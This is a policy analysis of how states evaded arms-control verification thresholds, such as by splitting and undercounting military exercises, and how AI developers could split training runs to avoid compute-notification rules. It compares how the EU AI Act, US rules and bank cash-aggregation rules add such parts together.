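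von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, credits the Vienna Document and two related treaties with creating a culture of openness between states. The number of visits can't prove this, because states that trust each other also find it easier to admit inspectors. But it does show that armies can accept foreign officers at short notice, year after year, without giving up the secrets they care about most.

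Western states also opened large exercises to observers when the rules required it. Litzenberger cites the American-led Saber Guardian exercise in 2017, which involved about 25,000 troops. Russian inspectors visited a NATO exercise in 2015, a year after relations had broken down over Crimea.

The system was also useful in the 2014 crisis. By October of that year, Ukraine had accepted 19 verification visits, far more than it was obliged to, and 27 states had taken part in them. But inspectors could not work in the parts of the country the government did not control, where they would have learned most.

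The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judges that agreements of this kind can at best give early warning when a state has decided on war, and that the Vienna Document did so in 2022. This modest standard is the right one for a notification rule. If a government does not answer a question it has promised to answer within 48 hours, other governments learn something about its intentions.

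### How quickly three inspections run out

On 19 March 2014, the day after President Putin signed the treaty annexing Crimea, a Russian defence official said that an upcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last in Russia that year because other states had used up the quota (Interfax, *Defense Ministry*, 2014). The Vienna Document therefore did not require Russia to accept another inspection in the remaining nine months of the year, even though it was fighting over Ukrainian territory.

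The quota encourages this result. All the other states share the same three inspection slots, and none can reserve one for later. A government that waits for a suspicious exercise in September may find that others used them all in January. It is therefore rational to inspect early, even though the host can then plan the rest of its year knowing it can refuse any more inspections.

A friendly government can also use up one of the three inspections allowed each year, because an inspection by an ally counts just as much as one by a rival. The negotiators at Stockholm knew this. In an annex, the CSCE recorded that states would not use their right to belong to alliances to circumvent the inspection system, and it specifically mentioned the limit of three. This was a promise, and nobody had the power to rule that an ally's inspection didn't count.

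A simple calculation shows how little three visits can cover. Suppose a large state holds 40 substantial exercises in a year, and one of them is well above the size it declared. If the inspectors have no other information and choose three at random, the probability that they visit the right one is:

3 / 40 = 7.5%

If allies have already used two of the three places, it falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Cheating more often does not raise the host's risk by much. With two oversized exercises among the 40, the probability that three inspections reach at least one of them is:

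1 − (38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38) ≈ 15%

Inspectors who choose the right exercise may still visit at the wrong time. Three 48-hour inspections cover six days a year, and a force may exceed the threshold on only a few days of a longer exercise.

Inspectors do much better if they know where to look. If satellite images and intercepted communications reduce the 40 exercises to six suspicious ones, three inspections have a 50% chance of reaching the oversized one. Inspectors with a small quota can therefore confirm a suspicion, but they still need intelligence to form it. In the Stockholm text, the states acknowledged the role of "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence systems. The same arithmetic would apply to inspectors choosing among computing sites.

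States can accept more than the rules require, as Ukraine did in 2014, but a government with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

### Open Skies and the Kaliningrad limit

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, gave states another way to check by letting them fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory. Unlike the Vienna Document, it was legally binding, and it set higher quotas. Russia and Belarus together had to accept 42 flights a year, as did the United States. By 2020 the parties had carried out more than 1,500 flights, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The Russian Foreign Ministry counted more than 500 over Russia.

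The treaty did not let a state declare any area off limits. A host could restrict or change a flight only for weather or safety reasons, but safety can be interpreted broadly. After a Polish flight in 2014 over Kaliningrad, a small and heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, Russia complained that the flight had endangered civil aviation. It then limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres.

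The treaty allowed flights of up to 5,500 kilometres from Kubinka, the airfield near Moscow where these missions started. Within that distance, Russia set a lower limit for flying over Kaliningrad. In a text reproduced on the blog Vessel of Interest (2016), the US State Department objected that no provision allowed a state to do this. The region remained open and observers could still use their full quota of flights, but each flight over Kaliningrad could cover less ground. A count of completed flights would not have revealed the restriction.

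The same text describes how Russia made an American mission change its agreed route in 2014 by claiming force majeure over a VIP's movements. The State Department considered the claim improper. Russia also refused flights over Chechnya and limited access to an area over Moscow (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

Another dispute was about a definition. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a state that is not a party. Since 2010 Russia has applied this rule to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that it recognises as independent states but that most governments regard as part of Georgia, which is a party. By treating the regions as states outside the treaty, Russia closed a strip of its own territory to flights.

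These moves led to countermeasures. Georgia banned Russian observation flights in 2012, and in 2017 the United States limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii. In 2018 the dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented agreement on the annual distribution of quotas, so no regular flights took place. The next year Russia refused a Canadian and American flight over one of its military exercises, citing flight safety. Russia said it had offered another slot, which the United States rejected, but a flight after the exercise had ended would have revealed little about it.

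Davis recounts that even the United States found it hard to say when Russia's conduct amounted to a breach. It raised serious concerns in its public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The United States left the treaty that November, and Russia followed in 2021.

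The Vienna Document remained, but Russia stopped implementing it, including the annual exchange of data and inspections, after invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia also complained that Bulgaria, Poland and France had breached the document by not admitting its inspectors, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). Belarus, Russia's closest ally, continued to give notice of exercises and request inspections in NATO states. Since the document provides no penalties, a government whose inspectors are turned away can protest and turn away the other side's inspectors in return.

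## How did states keep large exercises below the thresholds?

Russia's main annual exercise rotates among its military districts and is named after the region: Zapad (west), Vostok (east), Tsentr (centre) or Kavkaz (Caucasus). Between 2009 and 2017 it took place five times in the western or southern district, where the Vienna Document applies. NATO's *ZAPAD 2017 and Euro-Atlantic Security* (2017) lists the troop numbers Russia declared for these exercises as 11,900, 8,000, 11,920, 12,500 and 12,700. All five are below 13,000, the number at which a host must invite observers, and four are within 1,100 of it. Russia declared 20,000 troops in 2010 and 100,000 in 2014 for exercises in the eastern district, which is beyond the Urals, where the Vienna Document does not apply.

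This pattern suggests that the threshold mattered to Russia, but it doesn't show how Russia stayed below it. Russia may have held smaller exercises in Europe, which is lawful, or held large ones and declared only part of them. Outsiders can tell which only if they have good estimates of their own of the exercises' size, and many published estimates are poor.

### One exercise counted as several

In 2009 Russia presented a set of exercises called Osen ("autumn") as three separate ones: Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary by Igor Sutyagin of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes this as a standard Russian method.

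Kavkaz-2016 is harder to judge because sources put its size at 12,500, 120,000 or 222,000. The first two figures both come from a statement that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, made on 9 September 2016. He said that more than 120,000 people had taken part at different times in three military districts, and that no more than 12,500 troops had been involved at any one time in the Southern Military District. TASS (2016) reported that the 120,000 figure included staff from civilian ministries and specialists from the Central Bank.

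NATO's table lists 12,500 as the announced number and 120,000 as the estimate, which makes the 120,000 look like a Western finding when it was Russia's own total. The Jamestown Foundation's *Novel Developments in Russia's Latest Snap Exercise* (2016) suggests that the 120,000 also included people from a separate exercise in late August. Sutyagin writes that Russia afterwards announced a figure of 222,000, but gives no source. That figure is almost twice Gerasimov's total and is best ignored.

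The threshold applies to the peak number of troops, not to everyone who took part over several weeks, so the 120,000 figure doesn't prove a breach. But Gerasimov's defence is incomplete because he gave the peak for only one district, and the rule covers all troops, in any district, who are in the same exercise under a single operational command. If 500 more soldiers were training under that command in the Western Military District on the busiest day, Russia should have invited observers from every participating state.

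Russia announced Kavkaz-2016, as it had to for an exercise of 12,500 troops, and invited the military attachés based in Moscow. According to PISM's *Kavkaz 2016* (2016), most of the exercise took place in Crimea, which Russia had annexed two years earlier, and European attachés declined to observe that part.

### Counting the soldiers of Zapad-2017

For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops. RFE/RL reported that 7,200 were Belarusian and 5,500 Russian, and that about 3,000 of the Russians would train in Belarus. That put about 10,200 troops in Belarus, enough to require notice but not observers, and about 2,500 in Russia, which gave no notice of its part of the exercise. According to TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017), the Russian side said it did not have to invite observers because the total was 12,700.

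Other governments and analysts published much higher figures. Just before the exercise, Sutyagin collected several of them in another commentary, RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). After the exercise, he used RUSI's *RDS Special* (2017) to list the units he could identify. Giles's *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017* (2018) compares the estimates.

| Estimate by | Published | Troops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
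| Ukraine | Before | 240,000 | Official claim |
| Lithuania | Before | 140,000 | Official claim |
| Polish General Staff | Before | About 100,000 | Official claim |
| Sutyagin | Before | 65,000–70,000 | Equipment notices, railway bookings, officers' statements |
| NATO | After | 60,000–70,000 | Unnamed foreign analysts |
| Sutyagin | After | About 48,000 | List of units from open sources |
| Michael Kofman, US analyst | After | 45,000 | Analyst's estimate across several districts |

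The best-known figure was 100,000, which both NATO's secretary general and Germany's defence minister used before the exercise. Giles found no visible evidence for it, but the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* repeats it. According to Giles, such estimates grow when people count everything the Russian armed forces do in the same week as part of Zapad, a method that would also turn many small, unrelated NATO exercises into one huge operation.

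Sutyagin's first estimate was too high for a different reason. He based it on a railway booking, which shows how much an army could move, and that may be far more than it does move. The Russian defence ministry had ordered 4,162 wagons for transport to Belarus, and he took this as a sign that a whole tank division of about 9,600 soldiers was on its way. After the exercise he could identify only parts of that division in Belarus, and his new total assumed that Belarus's figure of about 3,100 Russian soldiers there was correct.

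His evidence about the troops in Russia is better. Russia declared 110 tanks, 200 armoured combat vehicles and 50 artillery pieces on its own territory, but only 2,500 soldiers. Sutyagin matched the equipment to particular regiments and calculated that those regiments had about 4,700 soldiers. This alone would have raised the total for both countries to 14,900.

After the exercise he put the number of troops in the officially declared areas at about 23,000. A narrower count also exceeds the threshold of 13,000. The units whose strength he gives at the three declared Russian training ranges add up to about 7,100 soldiers, and Belarus reported 10,175 on its territory, for a total of roughly 17,300. His unit strengths are estimates, but they would have to be about two and a half times too high for the total to fall below the threshold. Zapad-2017 was therefore probably less than half the size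 that NATO leaders had predicted and still large enough to require observers.

Kavkaz-2008, an earlier exercise, provides rare evidence of why a state understated its troop numbers. Russia declared 8,000 troops, and General Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper at the time that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers. According to Sutyagin, official Russian sources later gave a figure of 15,000. NATO's table lists 40,000, but the accompanying article uses that number for the force that invaded Georgia a few days later, so it is a poor measure of the exercise.

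### Zapad-2021 and the meaning of "single operational command"

Four years later the Russian government itself published the large number. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led its delegation at the arms control talks in Vienna, announced that up to 200,000 people would take part in Zapad-2021 in Russia and Belarus, but that only 6,400 of those in Russia fell under the Vienna Document (Gavrilov, *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise*, 2021). Belarus's chief of staff put the figure for Belarusian territory at 12,800, according to Rochan Consulting's *Zapad-2021 Strategic-Operational exercise* (2021).

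The United States Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021) asked how an exercise of 200,000 troops could appear in Russia's formal notice as "approximately 7,500 troops". It asked how Russia interpreted "single operational command" and why all of Zapad did not count as one activity under such a command. It also asked why Russia had not announced the exercise by November 2019, since the rules required about two years' warning for exercises of more than 40,000 troops. According to the US statement in the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021), Russia declined to explain its count and told the United States to read the Vienna Document.

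In October 2021, the Russian delegation to the OSCE set out Russia's legal position in *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021*. It said that Russia had sent its notice 42 days in advance, that no more than 6,400 of its own troops were covered by the rules, and that the Russian part of the exercise had stayed below 9,000 troops even with foreign contingents. The delegation argued that Russia therefore had no duty to invite observers and had "complied in full".

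The delegation weakened this argument in the same statement by describing an exercise with a "single scenario" directed by the two countries' chiefs of staff. Russia could reply that directing an exercise is different from commanding the troops in the field, and the disputed phrase allows that reading. But Russia would find it much harder to explain the number of troops at Mulino, a training area east of Moscow. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, Gerasimov said that 20,000 troops took part there on 13 September, more than twice the maximum that Russia gave for all its training grounds together. If his figure was right and these were mostly land forces, Russia broke the rule on observers even on a narrow reading.

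There is also reason to doubt the figure of 200,000 participants. Gavrilov listed 290 tanks and 240 artillery pieces, rocket launchers and mortars for the entire exercise, or one tank for every 690 participants. Both equipment totals are exactly ten below the levels that require observers. Either Russia understated its equipment or most of the 200,000 people were not in the field with it. A government that wants to impress the public while avoiding foreign observers has a reason to exaggerate the number of participants and understate the amount of equipment.

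### Exercises that began without warning

After President Putin issued a decree on military readiness in 2013, Russia added large snap exercises to its annual programme. Under the Vienna Document's exception for such exercises, it had to notify other states only when the troops began.

Russia used this exception often. NATO's annual report for 2015, quoted by the Atlantic Council, counted at least 18 large snap exercises in three years, some with more than 100,000 troops. By November 2017 Gerasimov put the total at 24, or about five a year. The largest reportedly involved about 150,000 troops, more than ten times the number that requires observers at a planned exercise.

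One Russian snap exercise began on 16 March 2015 with a readiness test of the Northern Fleet, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North*. It soon expanded from the Barents and Baltic Seas to the whole country. Other governments had to work out its purpose while it was under way. They had good reason to worry, because in February 2014 Russia had used a snap exercise to conceal troop movements at the start of its operation in Ukraine.

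NATO (2015) accused Russia of having "deliberately circumvented" the rules by routinely using the exception. That description is fair, but routine use was not itself a breach, because the Vienna Document does not limit how often a state may order a snap exercise. Russia would have broken the rules if it had failed to give notice at the start, warned the troops in advance, or kept observers away from a sufficiently large exercise that lasted more than 72 hours. NATO also complained that Russia had announced over 4,000 exercises for 2015, more than ten times NATO's own number. This comparison is less useful, because a count of exercises of every size does not show how many were above a threshold.

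Whether Russia had to announce the snap exercise just before Kavkaz-2016 depends on how many troops took part. The exercise lasted from 25 to 31 August, well beyond 72 hours. PISM writes that Russia did not have to announce it, which is correct if about 4,000 regular soldiers took part, as the Russian army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* reported. The Jamestown Foundation considers that figure quite low. If the true number was above 13,000, Russia owed the other states both a notice and an invitation.

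### Army divisions under naval command

The clearest case of relabelling is older and concerns limits on equipment. On 19 November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the numbers of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, for example, and had to destroy or convert the rest.

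The Soviet Union then claimed that the limits did not apply to the equipment of its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. It had recently transferred at least three army motor-rifle divisions to coastal defence. The dispute involved more than 3,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces, which remained as useful for a land war as before.

The Soviet government argued that the negotiators had agreed from the start to leave naval forces out of the talks. The other signatories answered that the treaty counted every weapon of the listed types within the area, apart from a few specific exceptions that did not include coastal defence. They had the better argument, because the treaty defined a tank by its physical characteristics and location, so a tank under naval command still counted. Similarly, a computation that adjusts a model's parameters is still training even if a developer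 records it as research.

The Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before it signed the treaty. The move was lawful because the treaty's limits did not yet bind the Soviet Union and would never apply in that region, but it spared the weapons from destruction.

Both disputes ended on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union promised to offset the naval equipment with equal cuts in other units, though it did not concede the legal point. It also made a political commitment to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals. The other states got these concessions because the treaty was not yet in force and the US administration had refused to send it to the Senate until the Soviet Union settled the matter. Nobody had similar leverage over the Vienna Document, which was already in effect and needed no ratification.

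### Loopholes, breaches and Russia's complaints about NATO

According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Western officials usually accused Russia of exploiting loopholes in the Vienna Document rather than violating it. The Monitor itself judged in 2019 that Russia followed the letter of the text. That judgment is reasonable for the snap exercises, and Russia had at least an arguable case when it divided troops between commands. But it is too generous for Zapad-2017, where the evidence suggests that Russia undercounted soldiers at the training ranges it had declared.

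Russia accuses NATO states of the same methods. In September 2025 Bushuev (2025), the deputy head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, pointed to the Polish exercise Iron Defender in *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*. A Polish deputy defence minister had said in an interview that about 30,000 troops took part, while Poland had reported about 8,000 to the OSCE. The European Leadership Network also puts the number at more than 30,000.

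Poland's figure of 8,000 may have an innocent explanation, such as troops training at different times or under separate commands. But Russia gave the same kind of explanation for its Kavkaz-2016 and Zapad-2021 figures, and NATO governments did not accept it. Their objection would be stronger if Poland published how it arrived at its figure.

Bushuev also added Iron Defender to exercises in Germany, Finland and Lithuania to reach a total of 60,000 troops, arguing that they shared "a single underlying operational concept". This complaint is weaker because the parts of Zapad-2021 shared a name, scenario and leadership, whereas almost any exercises by allies preparing for the same threat share a concept. NATO has also opened some exercises in full. It announced Trident Juncture 2015, its biggest in more than a decade, a year in advance and promised to invite observers from all OSCE states. But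 the United States acknowledged in 2021 that Russia was not alone in applying its commitments selectively.

### The build-up before February 2022

In spring 2021 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its unusual military activity near the border. Russia gave no substantive answer, according to the US statement to the OSCE that October.

The following January, Russian forces began arriving in Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. The Belarusian defence ministry stated that fewer than 9,000 troops would take part, including 2,500 Russians. An exercise of that size did not require a notice under the rules. *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (Taranov, 2025) estimates the real number of Russian troops from railway traffic. Between mid-January and mid-February, 638 passenger wagons brought Russian troops to Belarus. At 50 to 72 soldiers per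 wagon, they carried between 32,000 and 46,000 troops.

These data are more reliable than those Sutyagin used in 2017, because they count the wagons that ran, not the wagons the ministry had ordered. The calculation assumes that every wagon was full, but even if the wagons had been only a third full, they would have carried more than 10,000 Russian soldiers. The trains also carried more than 7,000 pieces of military equipment.

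The United States and the Baltic states repeatedly asked Russia and Belarus for clarification. Lehti recounts that both replied that they were complying fully with the Vienna Document and criticised Western military activity. Russia stayed away from the OSCE meeting that Ukraine had requested. The United States estimated at that meeting, on 18 February, that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, compared with about 100,000 on 30 January. The estimate is not directly comparable with the troop thresholds because it included internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. It still shows how fast the force was growing.

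Russia invaded six days later, partly from Belarus. It could have sent accurate notices and invaded anyway, but by claiming the exercise was too small to require notice, it avoided having to admit observers to the force that was about to attack.

### Observers at Zapad-2025

Russia stopped implementing the Vienna Document after the invasion, but the argument over who had abandoned it continued. Bushuev called Russia's decision a countermeasure and complained that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands no longer sent Russia the invitations the document required. Graef (2025) confirms that EU and NATO policy no longer allowed military inspections in Russia and Belarus, as part of a refusal to conduct "business as usual" with either government.

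Belarus went further than the rules required for the Zapad-2025 exercise. In October 2024 it announced that the exercise would involve more than 13,000 troops, and it later said it would not invite Poland, Latvia or Estonia, which had not admitted Belarusian observers. In May 2025 Belarus and Russia roughly halved the planned number of troops and moved the Belarusian part of the exercise away from the western border. At the new declared size, Belarus no longer had to invite observers, but it invited all OSCE states. Diplomats and officers from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, while most NATO and EU members ignored the invitation.

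Belarus therefore cannot have cut its part of the exercise to keep observers out. Taranov argues that the cut was made because Russia needed its troops for the war in Ukraine. He estimated that only 350 to 500 of the 2,000 Russian soldiers declared had arrived in Belarus by 10 September.

But the Belarusian part was smaller. Lithuanian military intelligence expected 8,000 troops in Belarus and about 30,000 across Russia and Belarus. RUSI's *Wartime Zapad 2025 Exercise* argues that Russia kept the official numbers below the observation threshold by dividing the exercise into modules, as it had done since at least 2013. If these modules formed one exercise, Russia should have admitted observers to its part too.

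When invitations are voluntary, the host can also choose whom to invite and what they see. At Mulino in 2021, Russia received 134 foreign representatives but did not invite attachés from NATO countries, because NATO had not invited Russian attachés to one of its own exercises.

### Repairs that needed Russia's consent

In October 2019, 34 of the 57 OSCE states proposed a package of changes to the Vienna Document. The sponsors told the OSCE (2019) that they wanted to start rebuilding trust. The package would lower the thresholds for giving notice of exercises and inviting observers, give other states information on large snap exercises while these were under way, and allow inspections above the annual quota when a state had concerns about unusual activity. The German Federal Foreign Office said that Germany, which submitted the package, also wanted more frequent and comprehensive inspections.

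The additional inspections were probably the most valuable part. Ukraine could have requested one in spring 2021, when Russia did not answer its questions, even if other states had already used up Russia's quota. Russia might have refused, but it would have had to do so openly.

Lower thresholds would have helped against exercises declared at 12,700 troops, but much less against splitting. If Russia splits an exercise of 200,000 people into parts of 6,400, it needs 32 parts. Lowering the notification threshold from 9,000 to 5,000 would raise that number to just over 40, which would mainly add paperwork.

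A better remedy for splitting is to count linked exercises together. The United States in effect asked for this in 2021 when it argued that Zapad was one activity. States could agree to treat exercises as one if they share a scenario, a headquarters and overlapping dates, unless the host shows that they are independent. Such a rule would probably have covered both Osen-2009 and Zapad-2021. It would also cover some NATO exercises. Armies often train at the same time for unrelated reasons, so the host would need a real chance to show that its exercises are independent.

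All of this required consensus, so any OSCE state could veto it. A week after the sponsors presented their package, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that even a technical reissue of the Vienna Document made "no sense" while NATO sought to restrain Russia (TASS, *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*). In October 2021 Russia blocked such a reissue, which would only have combined the 2011 text with decisions that all states had already adopted. It demanded that NATO first give up its policy of "containment", and argued that states had always made the most progress on confidence-building during periods of cooperation.

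The history supports that last point, since the Stockholm and first Vienna agreements came as the Cold War was ending. But if states can improve the rules only when relations are good, they won't be able to do so when they most need to.

Western governments had missed an earlier chance to modernise the Vienna Document. Russia proposed doing so several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its commitments under the CFE Treaty in 2007, according to the Arms Control Association. A 2019 Russian study published by the PIR Center (2022) lists what Russia could still have asked for: information on troops that NATO rotates through other countries, measures covering navies, and inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. Western governments might have granted some of these in exchange for rules on snap exercises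 and splitting. The study also notes that Russia could address Western concerns without a new agreement, by making its readiness checks more transparent and opening major exercises to full observation. By March 2025, a lack of consensus had paralysed the OSCE forum that would have to negotiate any such changes, Graef writes.

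## Can a large run be split, and which rules add the parts together?

A developer can avoid a notification rule by splitting a training run if the threshold applies to something easy to divide, such as computing jobs or subsidiaries. Russia similarly kept its declared troop numbers low by dividing exercises between commands. Splitting a run doesn't help the developer if the threshold applies to the total number of operations that went into the finished model.

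### Five units a rule could count

A developer can split a run in sequence by stopping it, saving the parameters and continuing from the saved copy later. Developers save such copies anyway in case a machine fails, so this adds almost no work. In a parallel split, several groups of chips work at the same time. The groups can exchange results throughout the run, or each can train its own copy of the model and the developer can average the parameters at the end. A parallel split is technically harder than a sequential one, especially over long distances. The developer can also give parts of the work to affiliates or contractors, so that on paper no single company performs all of it.

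A rule could add up the operations for each computing job, site, model, developer or corporate group. Suppose three runs use 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The table shows the largest total under each kind of rule, in units of 10^24 FLOP, so a notice is due above 10. The first four arrangements each produce a single model, and the last produces three.

| Unit counted | One company, three runs in turn at one site | One company, three sites, parameters merged | Three affiliates in turn, each at its own site | Three unrelated firms in turn, each at its own site | One company, three separate models at one site |
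|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Site | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Model | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Developer | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Corporate group | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

A rule that counts compute by job never requires a notice here. Counting by site is little better. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre joined by a fast network. A company with 60,000 H100 chips in each of two data centres would have been below the reporting level at both, even if it used all 120,000 for one model.

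Counting by developer or by group has the opposite fault, as the last column shows. It adds together the computation used for a company's three modest models, though none of them is likely to be as capable as one model trained with all of it. Under such a rule, a laboratory that trains dozens of small models would eventually have to report.

The model is therefore the best unit for a rule about capabilities. But a company could train three specialised models and sell them as one product that sends each question to the most suitable model, and the count would stay at 4. The law also has to name a company that must send the notice, which is difficult when affiliates or unrelated firms are involved.

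### How the EU follows a model

The AI Act counts compute per model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model, even after release. A company that performs the three runs in sequence therefore has one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, however long it waits between them.

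The annex to the guidelines requires a provider that merges or averages several sets of parameters, or starts from existing ones, to count the computation used to train those parameters. If a provider trains three copies in parallel with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and then combines them, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that hires a contractor to develop a model and then markets the model is still the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case.

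The rule for independent companies is looser. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, a company that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission of its modified version.

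When a company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. Otherwise it substitutes a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. These figures are usually lower than a third of the true amount, so a company gains nothing by not knowing it.

The rules work in the example with three unrelated firms. The firm in the middle doubles the computation in the model it received, so it becomes a provider with a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The last firm increases that total by half, so it also becomes a provider, and it has to notify because its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same reasoning covers the three affiliates, even if each insists that it worked on its own account.

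### Unequal parts and chains of firms

The EU rules work less well when the parts are unequal. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company B trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. A doesn't count B's work, because B did not do it on A's behalf. B's computation is slightly less than a third of A's, so B is not a provider, and neither company has to notify.

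If A and B belong to the same group, the Commission could argue that B acted on A's behalf. But the Act defines a provider as a person or body, so two subsidiaries could count as two providers, and the Commission would have to establish from the facts that B was acting for A. Its guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. It would be more reliable to presume that companies under common control act on one another's behalf unless they show otherwise.

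A series of unrelated firms can go further. If each adds just under a third of the computation in the model it received, the total after n modifications approaches:

C = B × (4/3)^n

If B, the computation in the first model, is just below 10^25 FLOP, one modification brings the total to about 1.3 × 10^25, three bring it to 2.4 × 10^25, and eight bring it to 10^26. If "the original model" means the one at the start of the chain, the total grows more slowly, reaching about 3.7 × 10^25 after eight modifications. The guidelines don't specify which reading is right. A chain of eight firms is improbable, but a chain of one or two is not, since many companies build on published models. At the prices assumed earlier, the first modification would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million.

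The relative test also exempts very large modifications of very large models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. The hypothetical developer could use its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama further and, by the indicative test, would not become a provider. If it used the same amount to train a new model, it would have to notify. The Commission could close this gap by setting the limit at a third of the original computation or 10^25 FLOP, whichever is lower.

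A rule could also judge a modification by how it changed the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research service, uses this test to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Behaviour is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure a modified model's behaviour before training it, so this test can't support prior notification.

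Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower limit for the United States while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. They recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the computation used to train the original model, whether in one step or in several instalments. They derived the figure from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. A 2% fall in error is about the smallest that researchers can distinguish from chance, and the increase in computation needed to produce it is:

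0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

Under this rule, company B's 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would count, because they are 32% of the original. The proposal is better than the one-third rule because it adds instalments together. But 15% is the point where improvement becomes detectable in general prediction, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which only 0.1% to 1% extra training greatly improved performance on some tasks.

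California has already closed one such gap. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was above 10^26 operations, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without passing the threshold. SB 53 counts the original run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

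The simplest fix for chains would be to count all the computation that went into a model's parameters, whoever did it. Any company whose training takes that total past 10^25 FLOP would have to notify. Companies that publish models would need to state one extra number, the total computation used to train them. The rule would also need a minimum, because by the end of 2024 Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, most made with very little computation. If the law ignored modifications below 10^23 FLOP, nobody who spent less than about $100,000 on training would have to keep count. Adding another 10^25 FLOP through exempt modifications would take at least a hundred of them.

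### What banks add together

American banks have dealt with splitting for decades. A bank must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The current regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires it to count all its domestic branches as one institution and to combine cash transactions if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at each of two branches on a Tuesday therefore triggers a report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also assigns deposits made at night or over a weekend to the next business day, so they are added to that day's total rather than counted separately.

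The rule also adds together transactions made through different accounts. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), from the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, gives the example of someone who pays $5,000 into a personal account and brings the day's total to $11,000 through another account. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank should add their transactions together if it finds that they are not, for example because they share staff and premises and pay one another's expenses. This approach would suit affiliated AI companies, which often share engineers, chips and parameters, though their close ties would justify presuming that they are not independent.

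If the banking rule were applied to training, a cloud company would have to add up a customer's jobs across all the company's data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, consider this relatively straightforward within one cloud company, which can see all the customer's work. Adding up jobs across several cloud companies would require them to exchange commercially sensitive data.

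They also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting a run between cloud companies impractical. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would need more than ten cloud companies to keep its use of each one below the threshold. This is persuasive for the largest runs, but a run at 1.2 times the threshold needs only two cloud companies, and a developer with its own data centres doesn't need any. The argument assumes that the rule counts everything a customer does with one cloud company. If the rule counts single jobs, a developer can split even an enormous run into consecutive jobs at one site, each below the threshold.

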